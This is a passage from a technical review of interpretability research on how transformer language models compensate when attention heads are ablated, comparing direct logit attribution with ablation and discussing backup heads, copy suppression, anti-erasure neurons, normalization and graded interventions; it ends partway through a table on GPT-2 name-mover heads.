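Researchers often use direct logit attribution as a shortcut instead of ablating every head. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) compared how people and language models answer everyday questions, such as whether soup on a table gets warmer or colder when someone turns on the stove. They sorted attention heads by whether they responded more to a scenario's content or to its abstract structure. Patching every head in every model would have taken too much computation, so they used direct logit attribution to extend this analysis to more models, 15 in all.

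To justify the shortcut, they estimated the effects of the same heads by both direct logit attribution and ablation. They report a very strong Pearson correlation between the two estimates across heads.

That is a reasonable check on whether direct logit attribution finds the heads with the biggest effects, but a much weaker check on the size of those effects, because correlation ignores scale. If later components cut every head's effect by 70%, the correlation would still be perfect. The correlation can also be high when the two methods disagree about most heads. For example, suppose 96 of a model's 100 heads have no direct effect and total effects of either +0.1 or −0.1. The other four, all late, have direct effects of 1, 2, 2 and 3, and compensation reduces each by 40%. The correlation over all 100 heads is 0.93, although direct logit attribution misses the effects of 96 heads and overstates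 those of the other four.

The strong correlation Studdiford and Lupyan found does not contradict the weak one McGrath and colleagues found in the Chinchilla model, because the former compared different heads and the latter compared different prompts within a single layer. Direct logit attribution can identify a model's most influential heads without reliably showing how much one of them matters on a given prompt.

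Depth could matter for the main result of the everyday reasoning study, because the content-sensitive heads tended to lie in earlier layers than the abstraction-sensitive ones, and the shortcut is most likely to miss something in early layers. Studdiford and Lupyan followed up with real ablations. Zeroing the most content-sensitive heads reduced the match between model and human answers more than zeroing random heads did. So the shortcut found heads that matter as a group, although it may have missed others.

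Heads well before the output can also affect the answer's logits directly. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) studies a transformer that fills in Sudoku grids. Some of its middle-layer heads track one part of the grid, such as a set of three columns, and direct logit attribution showed that they lower the scores of digits already used there. Mean ablation supported this result. Ablating two such heads, in layers 4 and 5, changed the relevant scores by 1.43 and 1.69 logits, compared with −0.17 and −0.22 for control parts of the grid. The two methods agree on the direction and location of the effects, though partial compensation could still have reduced their size. This agreement suggests that a head's function matters more than its layer number, and that depth predicts reliability mainly because early heads more often act through other components.

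Direct and total effects can also disagree for heads that do point towards the answer. *Influence Score and Transformers interpretability* (2026) selects heads in a classifier by how strongly their outputs point towards its decision. Removing the top six heads lowered the F1 score (which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1) by only 0.009 for one group of examples and 0.015 for another. The paper's explanation is that the network is oversized and redundant, so the remaining parts make up for the loss. That is plausible, but F1 changes only when a decision flips, so the classifier's underlying scores may have changed much more than F1 did.

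Ablating larger sets of heads can have much bigger effects. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, looked for heads that retrieve a fact from a long text when the answer doesn't copy the text's wording. They projected each head's output onto the answer's output direction, then scored the head by the contribution from the relevant passage minus the average contribution from stretches of the same length elsewhere. They ablated the top heads by replacing each head's query vector with an average one, so that the current token no longer controlled where the head attended. In Qwen3-8B, ablating the top 50 heads lowered the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones from 0.401 to 0.000. Ablating randomly chosen heads never lowered it below 0.358.

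Projection was not always the better way to choose heads. In Gemma-3-27B, the top 20 heads by projection left an overlap of 0.369, while 20 heads chosen by attention alone reduced it to 0.118.

### Does the depth profile reflect the instrument?

Both depth profiles measure compensation relative to a head's direct effect. An early head often contributes mainly through later heads, so its direct effect is small even when the model depends on it heavily. Other components would compensate for such a head by supplying the same information, which neither study measures. Self-repair may therefore appear concentrated in later layers partly because heads there have larger direct effects to repair.

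Suppose an early head adds 0.1 to the correct token's logit directly and also supplies a cue that a later head uses to add another 2.0. Without compensation, removing the early head would lower the logit by 2.1. But suppose a backup supplies most of the same cue, so the later head still adds 1.5. The logit then falls by 0.1 directly and by 0.5 through the later head, for a total effect of 0.6. The backup has prevented 1.5 of the 2.1 drop, or 71%, yet the self-repair formula gives 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.5, which counts as breakage.

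The formula gives the wrong result here because it compares the total effect with the direct effect instead of with the loss that would have occurred without compensation. The direct effect and that loss are almost the same for a late head, whose influence is nearly all direct. For an early head they can differ by a factor of 20, as they do in this example.

Rushing and Nanda call their focus on direct effects a strong limitation and leave open whether the mechanisms they found apply to other kinds of contribution. McGrath and colleagues ask whether the Hydra effect occurs for features, the intermediate information that layers pass on, as well as for effects on the logits. In their own example, they could not tell whether attention layer 20 had replaced only layer 18's lost direct effect on the answer or also the information that layer 18 would have supplied to later layers.

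A head's direct effect is exact at any depth, but it becomes a less reliable measure of the head's whole contribution. The objection does not cast doubt on the results as a description of how later layers repair direct effects.

The measurement method can explain at most part of the Chinchilla profile's shape. Direct effects capture more of a layer's contribution the closer the layer is to the output. If that alone produced the profile, the relation should keep getting stronger up to the last layer, but it peaks at layer 23 of 32 and then weakens. It weakens because fewer later layers remain. The measurement method could still explain the rise before layer 23.

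If hidden compensation were complete, removing an early layer would have very little total effect. The total effects of early layers are large, so compensation was incomplete for the layers and prompts tested, but it could still have been as large as the 71% in the example.

Gema and colleagues found that scores were highest in late layers in the Qwen3 models and Gemma-3-27B, though more spread out in Gemma-3-12B and OLMo-3.1-32B. To test whether the projection itself favoured late heads, they repeated the Gemma-3-27B analysis with a tuned lens, which learns a separate translation from each layer's residual stream to the output scores. The high scores were still concentrated in late layers. In Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B, they instead used activation patching, which also captures indirect effects, and the top ten heads were again mostly in upper layers.

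But the two methods largely picked different heads. Only two of the top ten matched in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B. Gema and colleagues conclude that the heads they found matter as a group and should not be read as individually essential. For claims about single heads, the disagreement over heads matters at least as much as the agreement on layers.

Their checks also concern where the heads that retrieve answers are, not where compensation happens. A tuned lens corrects for the different ways layers encode information about the output, but it does not capture information used only by another head. Patching does capture it, but compensation can hide its effect, so an early head with a good backup would get a low patching score and look unimportant.

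Using a measure that does not depend on the output directions, Patrawala and colleagues found that neighbouring layers opposed each other most clearly in the first two-thirds of the network. Their result concerns whole layers and vectors in the residual stream, so a correction they detect might have no effect on the answer. Still, it makes it hard to argue that compensation happens mainly in late layers just because the repair of direct effects does.

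Some early heads may have no backup. Rushing and Nanda mention that previous token heads and induction heads do not seem to show self-repair, perhaps because they are needed on almost every prompt, but they describe this as anecdotal and give no measurements. A better test would ablate an early head twice, once with all later components free to respond and once with its suspected backups held at their clean outputs. The difference between the two total effects would measure how much those backups compensate, without using direct logit attribution.

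## Which components compensate, and at what depth

A researcher must identify an ablated head's backups before holding them at their clean outputs. In several studies, researchers looked for these backups by measuring later components before and after an ablation. They found attention heads that take over the ablated head's work, heads and neurons that stop opposing that work, and a change in final normalization that raises the remaining scores. Most of the heads they ablated write directly to the output, so there is less evidence about early heads, and it is less direct.

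### Backup name movers

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads in the IOI circuit while checking whether they had missed any name movers. When knocking out all three reduced the logit difference by only 5%, they repeated their path patching search on the model with those heads knocked out. They took the eight heads that now had the largest direct influence and called them backup name movers.

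In the intact model, only four of these eight heads behaved much like name movers, though more weakly. Of the others, two attended equally to both names and copied both, one mostly copied the wrong name, and one seemed to copy the subjects of clauses. A head's normal behaviour is therefore a poor guide to whether it will take over.

In this architecture, only heads in layers 10 and 11 receive the output of name movers 9.6 and 9.9, so only those heads can respond to its loss. This compensation happens late because the name movers are late, so it does not show where compensation for an early head would happen.

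Compensation doesn't require dropout, which Wang and colleagues suspected was the cause. Rushing and Nanda found compensation in the Pythia models, which, like the Chinchilla model, were trained without dropout. Dropout might still strengthen the effect. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (*Copy Suppression*, 2023) found that one compensating mechanism is weaker in Pythia than in GPT-2, which was trained with dropout. But GPT-2 also uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to score them, while Pythia uses two, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of dropout.

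Rushing and Nanda suggest that the backups are ordinary name movers that come later in the model. On general text, some of them move names even when nothing is ablated. They also start moving names when they receive the residual stream that the name movers normally read. On this view, an earlier component writes a signal that a name is needed, and the first head to read it copies the name and writes a signal that this has been done. If that head is ablated, the first signal is still in the stream, and a later head reads it and copies the name.

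This explanation is part of the broader iterative inference hypothesis, that many layers refine a running guess at the output. Some heads behave as it predicts. When Rushing and Nanda added three times the output of head 21.1 in GPT-2 medium to the residual stream it reads, the head's direct effect fell, as if its task were already complete. Other heads wrote more instead. Rushing and Nanda call the hypothesis speculative and point out that the S-inhibition heads don't fit it well, because these heads belong to a circuit whose steps depend on each other.

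### Copy suppression

Heads can also compensate by doing less. The negative name movers in the IOI circuit, 10.7 and 11.10, are an example. McDougall and colleagues studied 10.7 on ordinary web text and found that it mostly performs one operation, which they call copy suppression:

1. Earlier components predict a token that has already appeared in the text. After "All's fair in love and", they predict "love".
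2. Head 10.7 picks up this prediction through its query and attends to the earlier "love".
3. The head writes a vector that lowers the score of "love", which makes "war" more likely.

The head's weights support both halves of the copy suppression mechanism. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten whose scores it lowers most. When McDougall and colleagues used a token's output direction as the query, the strongest match in the vocabulary was the same token in 95.7% of cases. When they then deleted everything the head does except copy suppression, 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions remained.

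On the IOI task, the name movers predict "Mary", so head 10.7 attends to "Mary" and lowers its score. When a researcher removes the name movers, head 10.7 has less of a prediction to suppress, so it subtracts less. This compensates for the removal, as the later component does in toy network (a).

To measure the share of self-repair this explains, McDougall and colleagues ablated the name movers and recorded how much each later component's direct contribution to the logit difference changed. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 accounted for 39% of the summed change. Backup heads were the other main contributors, and they respond the opposite way:

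| Type of head | While the name movers predict "Mary" | After the name movers are gone |
|---|---|---|
| Copy suppression | Attends more to "Mary" and lowers its score | Attends less and lowers the score less |
| Backup | Attends less to "Mary" | Attends more and raises the score |

The two types also seem to respond to different signals. McDougall and colleagues took the change that an ablation makes in the name movers' output, removed the part that points in the output direction of the correct name, and passed the rest to the later heads' queries. Most backup heads responded much as before, so the predicted name itself can't be the signal they respond to. Direct logit attribution therefore misses the part of a name mover's output that seems to control the backup heads.

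Suppressing heads also compensate for each other. When head 10.7 is ablated, the repeated token remains strongly predicted, and head 11.10 suppresses it more. McDougall and colleagues estimate that up to half of head 10.7's indirect effect on the model's loss passes through head 11.10. A single-head ablation can therefore understate how strongly a head opposes an output, just as it can understate how strongly a name mover supports one.

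Two of the three most negative heads on the IOI task in GPT-2 medium also showed the copy suppression pattern in their weights. Larger models may have the same mechanism, but McDougall and colleagues don't claim to understand how it works there.

### Anti-erasure neurons

MLP layers can compensate in a similar way. McGrath and colleagues found that later MLP layers partly erase what earlier components write, and that they erase less after an ablation. Rushing and Nanda call this reduction "anti-erasure" and trace it to individual neurons.

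One study resample-ablated head 10.11 in Pythia-160M and selected the 2% of tokens on which the final MLP layer, which comes after that head, compensated most. For each token, it identified the neuron in that layer whose direct effect rose the most. This neuron usually had a negative effect in the intact model and a less negative one after the ablation. The layer as a whole usually supported the correct token, so measuring only the layer's total effect would have hidden the neuron's negative effect.

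A few neurons can have large effects. On more than 40% of the tokens tested in Llama-7B, the most compensating neuron of the 11,008 in the layer made up for at least 10% of the direct effect of head 30.8. But the neuron with the largest increase among thousands will always appear to compensate. Rushing and Nanda suspect that about 40% of the neurons in a final layer change by small amounts that mostly cancel, so the top neurons are only part of the response.

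The compensating neurons also change from prompt to prompt. Even the most frequent one was among the top ten on only 16% of tokens. A researcher therefore can't deal with anti-erasure by freezing the same neurons in every experiment.

### An accounting identity for the whole response

These mechanisms come from separate experiments, which makes it hard to compare their sizes. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, put them into one equation. They identified retrieval heads, which include heads that attend from the final position to the correct name, and ranked them by direct logit attribution. They then set the outputs of the top heads to zero at every token position. For any such ablation on the IOI task,

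$$H = D - R - B - N$$

$H$, the harm, is the measured fall in the logit difference, and $D$, the deficit, is the direct contribution that the ablated heads lose. $R$, the release, is how much less the copy suppression heads subtract after the ablation. $B$, the backup response, is the net change in the direct contributions of all other heads and MLP layers. $N$ is the effect of final normalization.

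This is the earlier split of a total effect into a direct effect and a response, with the signs of the responses reversed and the later components sorted into groups. $H$ is the total effect of the ablated set and $D$ is its direct effect. The equation holds by definition, apart from tiny numerical errors, so it isn't evidence for any theory of compensation. It divides the difference in loss between $D$ and $H$ among the groups, and the result depends on which heads were classified beforehand as copy suppressors. If a suppressing head is left out of that class, its reduced suppression is counted as backup.

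In GPT-2 XL, ablating the top ten retrieval heads produced 0.97 logits of repair. Backup supplied 0.51 of this, release 0.32, and normalization the remaining 0.14. The copy suppression heads had been subtracting only 0.41 logits in the intact model, so more than three quarters of the possible release had already occurred. When Gupta and colleagues ablated twenty or more heads, backup supplied at least twice as much repair as release.

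Without normalization, release accounts for 0.32 of 0.83 logits, or 39%, the same share McDougall and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. The exact match is surely a coincidence, since the two studies ablated different heads in different models, but suppression explains a substantial minority of the repair in both.

### Less repair in larger models

Gupta and colleagues compared repair in six Pythia models of different sizes, at the point where ablating heads caused a deficit of 0.5 logits before compensation. They estimated this point by interpolating between ablations of different numbers of heads. In Pythia-410M, compensation restored about 0.55 logits, so the model did slightly better without the heads' contribution than with it. In Pythia-12B, compensation restored only about 0.12 logits, leaving a loss of about 0.38.

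Release explains much of the contrast between these two models, because the larger one has less suppression to release. In the intact model, the suppressing heads subtract about 1.1 logits at 410M, a quarter of the logit difference, compared with 0.2 at 12B.

Gupta and colleagues suggest that small models overshoot in their middle layers and then correct the answer downwards. When they converted the residual stream after each layer into output scores, the difference between the correct and wrong names' scores peaked before the output in the four smaller models but not in the two larger ones. However, the early peak disappeared when they compared the correct name with the vocabulary average instead of the wrong name. The overshoot may therefore depend on the choice of score, and they report no intervention showing that suppression develops to correct it.

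A second experiment measured repair without interpolation. Gupta and colleagues used one set of prompts to choose ablations that produced deficits of roughly 0.8 logits, then applied them unchanged to 2,000 new prompts. Because the deficits were similar but not identical, the results are best read one row at a time.

| Pythia model | Deficit $D$ | Release $R$ | Backup $B$ | Normalization $N$ | Harm $H$ |
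|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.02 | 0.05 | −0.23 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.56 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

The three smaller models repaired the whole loss, and the three larger ones repaired less than half of it. This looks more like a sudden drop between 1.4B and 2.8B than a steady decline. The mechanism also varied, with release accounting for most of the repair at 410M and none at 1B or 1.4B, where backup accounted for nearly all of it. Each size is a single trained model, and the study's error bars cover variation between prompts, not between training runs, so the drop could partly reflect differences between these particular models.

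These results show that the harm caused by ablating heads can be a misleading measure of their contribution. In Pythia-410M, the ablated heads directly supply 0.80 logits, yet ablating them makes them look slightly harmful. In Pythia-12B, heads that supply about the same amount look important. Pythia-12B has more layers than Pythia-410M but compensated far less, so having more later layers did not lead to more compensation.

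The check in a second model family, OPT, compares only the deficit left after release, $D - R$. This deficit grew across four model sizes from 125M to 6.7B, and release was slightly negative at 6.7B. The comparison doesn't measure the final harm, because backup and normalization can still repair what release leaves behind. When Gupta and colleagues ablated retrieval heads, both the smallest and the largest OPT models showed substantial repair.

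Gupta and colleagues found more direct support in OPT by damaging heads without deleting them. They rounded the retrieval heads' weights to 4-bit precision and divided the harm by the deficit. The ratio rose from 0.41 in OPT-125M to 0.98 in OPT-6.7B, and from 0.55 to 0.91 across the Pythia models, with some variation in between. Larger models therefore retained more of the damage in both families, at least on this task.

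### Holding the responders at their clean outputs

A small net backup response could mean that few heads respond, or that many respond in opposite directions. To distinguish these cases, Gupta and colleagues repeated the ablations while fixing selected heads' outputs at the final position to their values from the clean run and letting everything after those heads recompute. For each model, they selected the smallest set of heads that covered 90% of the positive backup response from attention on the first set of prompts. In another condition, they also fixed the outputs of the copy suppression heads.

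| Pythia model | Backup heads held | Harm, all free to respond | Harm, backup held | Harm, backup and suppression held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 9 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 1B | 1 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
| 1.4B | 14 | −0.03 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 2.8B | 19 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 6.9B | 32 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| 12B | 34 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

Holding the backup heads increased the harm in every model, so the larger models have protective responses too. In the 12B model, it added 0.30 logits of harm, but the net response of all the remaining heads outside the suppression group was only 0.07 logits. Gupta and colleagues suggest that helpful and harmful changes may cancel when a response involves many heads, but they have not tested this. The extra harm also includes whatever the held heads would have passed on to later components, so the two numbers need not match.

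The Pythia-1B result shows why it is hard to assign each component a fixed share of the repair. One head supplied nearly all the positive backup response, yet holding it added only 0.10 logits of harm. When Gupta and colleagues held the suppressing heads as well, the harm rose to 0.82, about the size of the deficit. The most likely explanation is that the backup head normally restores the prediction of the correct name, so the suppressing heads do not weaken their suppression. With the backup head held, the prediction weakens and the suppressing heads suppress it less, which compensates instead. Two mechanisms that compensate for each other can each look unimportant when tested alone, just as an ablated head can.

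In the three largest models, holding both groups fixed raised the harm above the deficit. Some of the remaining components were therefore making the loss worse, which suggests that the ablated heads also supply information that later components use. For those models, a head's direct effect is too small a baseline for measuring compensation. Without these responses, the harm would have been up to twice the deficit, as in the 2.8B model.

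Gupta and colleagues also cut only the direct link from the retrieval heads to selected later heads. The backup heads then hardly responded, so they seem to react to a wider change in the computation and not simply to the missing input from the ablated heads. If so, the trigger may pass through intermediate layers, which would leave less opportunity for this kind of backup after a very late head.

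This kind of test could reveal hidden compensation for an early head, but Gupta and colleagues ranked the ablated heads by their direct contribution to the answer, which favours heads that write directly to the output. None of these studies includes the same test on previous token heads or duplicate token heads.

### Correction between neighbouring layers

The best evidence of opposition earlier in the network comes from models with nothing ablated. Patrawala and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each layer's combined contribution and the next layer's on about 100,000 tokens of text. This measure is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. Neighbouring layers opposed each other in five of the seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), where the average similarity was about −0.2 and some pairs reached −0.4.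 Layers further apart did not oppose each other in this way.

If two neighbouring layers write vectors of equal length, a cosine of −0.2 means that the second layer cancels a fifth of the first layer's vector. Unrelated vectors in 4,096 dimensions would almost never have a cosine this far from zero. This partial cancellation is strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers. OLMo 7B learned it during pretraining, starting about a fifth of the way through.

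MLP layers seem to do most of the correcting. The outputs of attention layers tended to point in the same direction as those of other attention layers, while the outputs of MLP layers partly opposed those of both the preceding MLP layer and the attention layer just before them. In models that run the two sublayers in sequence, the first component to oppose a head may therefore be the MLP in the head's own layer.

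Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer produces several possible features and the next removes those that don't fit the context. In the number "1,808,202", for example, an early layer might produce features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million" at one of the digits before a later layer removes the wrong ones. They found more corrections on numbers, dates and punctuation than on ordinary words, and more at later positions in long texts. Both results fit the idea, but the team didn't test it.

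The vector that a head in an early or middle layer writes may differ substantially from what remains of it one layer later. Direct logit attribution counts the whole vector even if the next MLP cancels part of it. Ablating the head removes both the vector and the MLP's correction to it, so the total effect reflects only the part that would have remained.

The study doesn't show how much correction any single head receives. A layer's contribution combines the outputs of all its heads and its MLP, so the next layer could be counteracting only the MLP's output. The correction also cancels some directions and reinforces others, so one head's output could be almost entirely cancelled while another's in the same layer is reinforced, and the layer's average would not describe either head.

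The models that show this correction also overlap little with those behind the single-head evidence, since GPT-2 lacks it and the study didn't include Pythia. Phi was the other family without it, and Patrawala and colleagues suggest that dropout may be the reason, because both GPT-2 and Phi-3 apply it after their sublayers. If that is right, dropout reduces this form of compensation, whereas Wang and colleagues guessed that it encourages backup heads. A head-by-head study in Llama or Gemma could show whether the correction matters for attribution.

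### The dispute over final normalization

Final normalization can make up for a loss without any later component reacting. Removing a head usually shortens the residual stream, because the head's output tends to point in the same direction as the rest of it. The model then divides by a smaller scale and every remaining contribution grows. If $S$ is the scale before the ablation and $S'$ the scale after it, Rushing and Nanda show that the change in a token's logit, with all later components frozen, is

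$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\,\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DE}_h$$

where $\Delta\mathrm{DE}_h$ is the change in the head's direct effect. The first term can be large even when the scale barely moves, because it multiplies the token's whole logit. Suppose the logit is 15, the head directly supplies 0.5 of it, and the scale falls so that $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. A 2% change in scale has made up for more than half of the head's contribution.

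Rushing and Nanda estimated that, across models, normalization makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect when the head is ablated. For one last-layer head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where its direct effect was highest, the normalization scale shrank in 90.66% of cases after resample ablation, 98.75% after mean ablation and 100% after zero ablation.

The two later studies report a much smaller effect from normalization. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they measured to it. Gupta and colleagues found that normalization never restored more than 0.21 logits in GPT-2 XL, and that it slightly increased the harm once they had ablated more than about 140 heads.

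| Study | Intervention | What normalization is compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rushing and Nanda | Resample-ablates one head | The head's direct effect on the correct token's logit | About 30% |
| Ahmad and colleagues | Pushes a neuron towards its value on an opposite statement | The change in one later component's contribution to a true/false verdict | At most 4.5% |
| Gupta and colleagues | Zeroes many heads together | Nothing, since the result is in logits of the difference between two names | At most 0.21 logits |

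These figures conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. Ahmad and colleagues asked whether rescaling could explain why a particular later component changes its contribution. In Qwen2.5-7B, one such neuron went from lowering the correct verdict by 2.86 logits on true statements to raising it by 4.08 under their strongest intervention. The scale changed by about 11%, which could account for only 0.315 of that 6.94-logit swing, or 4.5%. Rescaling also can't reverse the sign of a contribution. A change of a few percent is negligible for one neuron like this, but it can add up to a lot across every contribution to a token's logit. Rushing and Nanda compared that sum with the effect of a single head.

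The interventions also affect the normalization scale differently. Ahmad and colleagues replaced one signal with its opposite. This often increased the residual stream's norm, so normalization weakened the remaining contributions. They accept that normalization contributes to self-repair when researchers delete a component, and say that such experiments should hold the scale fixed.

Gupta and colleagues did delete heads, so the choice of score probably matters more when comparing their results with Rushing and Nanda's. In the example above, the same 2% change in scale would restore only 0.08 of a logit difference of 4, instead of 0.30 of a logit of 15. Dividing $N$ by $D$ in the Pythia experiment gives a fraction closer to Rushing and Nanda's. It ranges from 1% for the 6.9B model to 15% for the 410M model, still well below 30%.

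The 30% figure may also be too high for an ordinary token, because Rushing and Nanda calculated it on the 2% of tokens where each head had its highest direct effect. They also clipped each token's percentage to between 0 and 100, which turns negative values into zeros and can produce a positive average from noise. They describe the figure as a sign that the effect exists, not as a precise estimate. In their summary they call it a share of self-repair, but they calculated it as a share of the direct effect, and self-repair and direct effect differ whenever repair is incomplete.

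How much normalization matters depends on the head's layer. For a last-layer head in Pythia, only normalization can respond, so freezing the scale makes the total effect equal the direct effect. For a head in an earlier layer, every later head and MLP can still respond when the scale is frozen, and the accounting on the IOI task suggests that they usually contribute more than normalization does.

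## Evidence from removing a signal by degrees

A single ablation measures a later component only with the earlier signal intact and with it gone, which doesn't show how the component responds to signal strengths in between. In the toy networks, only partial removals distinguished the backup from the counterweight. Ahmad and colleagues partially removed signals in trained models and concluded that most compensating components had been responding to the earlier signal all along.

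### The dose scale

In Ahmad and colleagues' main task, a model judges whether a short factual statement is true or false. Each true statement, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris", has a false partner that differs only in the fact it asserts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome". The score, called the verdict margin, is the average logit of the correct answer's various spellings minus the average logit of the wrong answer's. They kept only the pairs on which a model judged both statements correctly, which left 478 to 598 pairs per model.

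In each model, they identified a "core" of one or two MLP neurons that account for much of the verdict. Replacing the core's activation with its activation on the partner statement cut the model's margin by 53 to 57%.

To remove this signal gradually, they placed the core's activation on a scale between its values on the two statements. Let $a$ be its value on the current prompt and $a'$ its value on the partner prompt. The midpoint is $m = (a + a')/2$, the contrast is $\Delta = a' - a$, and the activation at dose $\lambda$ is

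$$a(\lambda) = m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\Delta$$

At $\lambda = +1$ the neuron keeps its clean value. At 0 it has the midpoint value on both prompts, so it no longer carries information about which statement is true. At −1 it has the partner's value, which inverts the signal. A lower $\lambda$ therefore means a larger intervention. The fraction of the swap completed is $(1-\lambda)/2$, which is the $t$ in the earlier definition of linearity in dose.

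### Measuring a later component in the altered model

For each later unit $r$, such as a neuron, Ahmad and colleagues measured its contribution at every dose by nesting one intervention inside another:

1. They ran the prompt $x$ with the core at dose $\lambda$ and recorded the margin $D$.
2. They ran the partner prompt $x'$ with its core at the same dose, which puts the core equally far on the other side of the midpoint, and recorded the unit's activation.
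3. They ran $x$ again with the core still at dose $\lambda$, but gave the unit its activation from step 2.
4. They took the resulting fall in the margin as the unit's contribution at that dose.

In symbols,

$$E_r(\lambda) = D(x;\lambda) - D\big(x;\lambda,\ a_r \leftarrow a_r(x';\lambda)\big)$$

A positive value means that the unit supports the correct verdict. Everything after the unit recomputes, so this is a total effect.

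Ahmad and colleagues propose that this contribution follows a straight line, which they call the affine law:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda$$

The intercept $\mathrm{own}_r$ is what the unit contributes, using information from other routes, when the core carries no signal. The slope $\gamma_r$ measures how strongly the unit depends on the core. As the core's signal weakens, a unit with a positive slope, called a relay, contributes less, while a unit with a negative slope contributes more. Ahmad and colleagues call every unit with a negative slope a counterweight.

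That label covers more than components like the toy counterweight, which always opposed the head. For example, one neuron in layer 29 of Mistral-7B has an intercept of +0.251 and a slope of −0.048, so on the fitted line it adds about 0.20 to the margin in the clean model and about 0.30 after full inversion. It never opposes the verdict. A backup that had always been partly active would produce the same pattern.

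### Results in four models

Ahmad and colleagues fitted the line to three doses, $\lambda = +1$, 0 and −1, with one slope and separate intercepts for true and false statements. They then tested the fits, without refitting, on new measurements at $+\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$. The out-of-sample $R^2$ is the share of variation in those new measurements that the fitted lines predict. Layer numbers below start from 0.

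| Model | Layers in the model | Core layers | Layers of units with a reliable slope | Units with a reliable slope | Counterweights / relays | Out-of-sample $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 18 | 19–28 | 18 of 20 | 18 / 0 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | 28, 33 | 30–41 | 17 of 22 | 14 / 3 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 22, 24 | 23–27 | 14 of 16 | 9 / 5 | 0.90 |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 19, 20 | 22–31 | 19 of 23 | 11 / 8 | 0.65 |

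Of the 81 units that the cores could reach, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those were counterweights. The frozen lines missed the new measurements by a median of 9% of each unit's range. All four models had been trained to follow instructions, but the same counterweights also responded in the versions without that training.

Ahmad and colleagues chose the units by their weights, keeping those that promote or suppress words like "true", "false" or "fake" when projected onto the vocabulary. A component that affects the verdict through later attention might have no readable output words and so be missing from the sample. The 52-to-16 split therefore does not show that opposition is three times as common as relaying. The sample also contains no whole attention heads. Of the 68 units, 49 are MLP neurons, one is a direction from an MLP's weight matrix, and 18 are single channels or directions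 within the output of a head.

The weights partly predicted the size of a unit's slope. For each unit, Ahmad and colleagues compared the direction the core writes with the directions the unit reads, relative to 2,000 random readers in the same layer. The rank correlation between this alignment and the size of the slope ranged from 0.55 in Llama to 0.82 in Gemma. This suggests that the connection exists before any ablation, but alignment tracked the units' clean contributions about equally well, so it may reflect their general importance to the verdict. Alignment also does not predict whether a unit is a counterweight or a relay.

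Alignment has no effect unless the neuron is also in the right position in the network. One Qwen neuron in layer 22 was strongly aligned with the first core neuron, but its activation did not change at all because the two are in the same layer.

### How much the straight line shows

The doses of $+\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$ lie between the doses used for fitting, so any smooth curve should predict them reasonably well. A quadratic curve predicted them better than the line did, with about a sixth of the squared error after scaling by measurement noise. Adding the quadratic term changed the typical slope by only 0.6 to 2.5%, so the responses bend slightly, and the line is a good first approximation.

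The fit also depended on separate intercepts for true and false statements. With a single intercept, the out-of-sample $R^2$ for Mistral fell to −0.41, meaning the fit predicted worse than each unit's average would.

The nested measurement has a further limitation, because it can make a response look straighter than it is. It subtracts a run on the other side of the midpoint, and any bend that is the same on both sides cancels. The backup in the toy network adds $\max(0,\ 1.5 - \text{head output})$. Suppose its head writes 2.0 on one prompt and −2.0 on the partner:

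| Dose $\lambda$ | +1 | +½ | 0 | −½ | −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup's output on the prompt | 0.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Backup's output on the partner | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Measured contribution | −3.5 | −2.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 3.5 |

A line through the outer and middle doses predicts −1.75 at $+\tfrac12$, where the true value is −2.0. The error is less than 4% of the range, so this backup would be mistaken for a counterweight even though it writes nothing on the first prompt until the signal weakens. The results from the four models are therefore good evidence that these units respond smoothly when averaged over a pair, but weaker evidence that none of them has a threshold on a single prompt. Ahmad and colleagues say that their results do not rule out components that activate only under ablation.

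Beyond full inversion ($\lambda = -1$) the responses level off, and only 10 of the 68 units continued to follow their straight lines. This affects the most striking cases, in which a unit changes from opposing the correct verdict to supporting it. Ahmad and colleagues could estimate where the contribution crosses zero for 53 units, and for 32 of them the crossing came after full inversion. The Qwen neuron whose contribution swung by 6.94 logits under the strongest intervention still opposed the verdict at full inversion.

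### The name movers by degrees

The evidence on whole heads comes from the indirect object identification (IOI) task in GPT-2 small. Ahmad and colleagues gradually removed the signal from name-mover heads 9.6 and 9.9 together, using 300 pairs of prompts with the two names exchanged. Ten other heads in the known circuit are in layers 10 and 11, so they can respond to the change. The reference activation came from an unaltered run on the other prompt in each pair, so bends in the response curve did not cancel, whereas they do in the nested version.

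| Head | Role | Slope | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −0.886 | Straight line |
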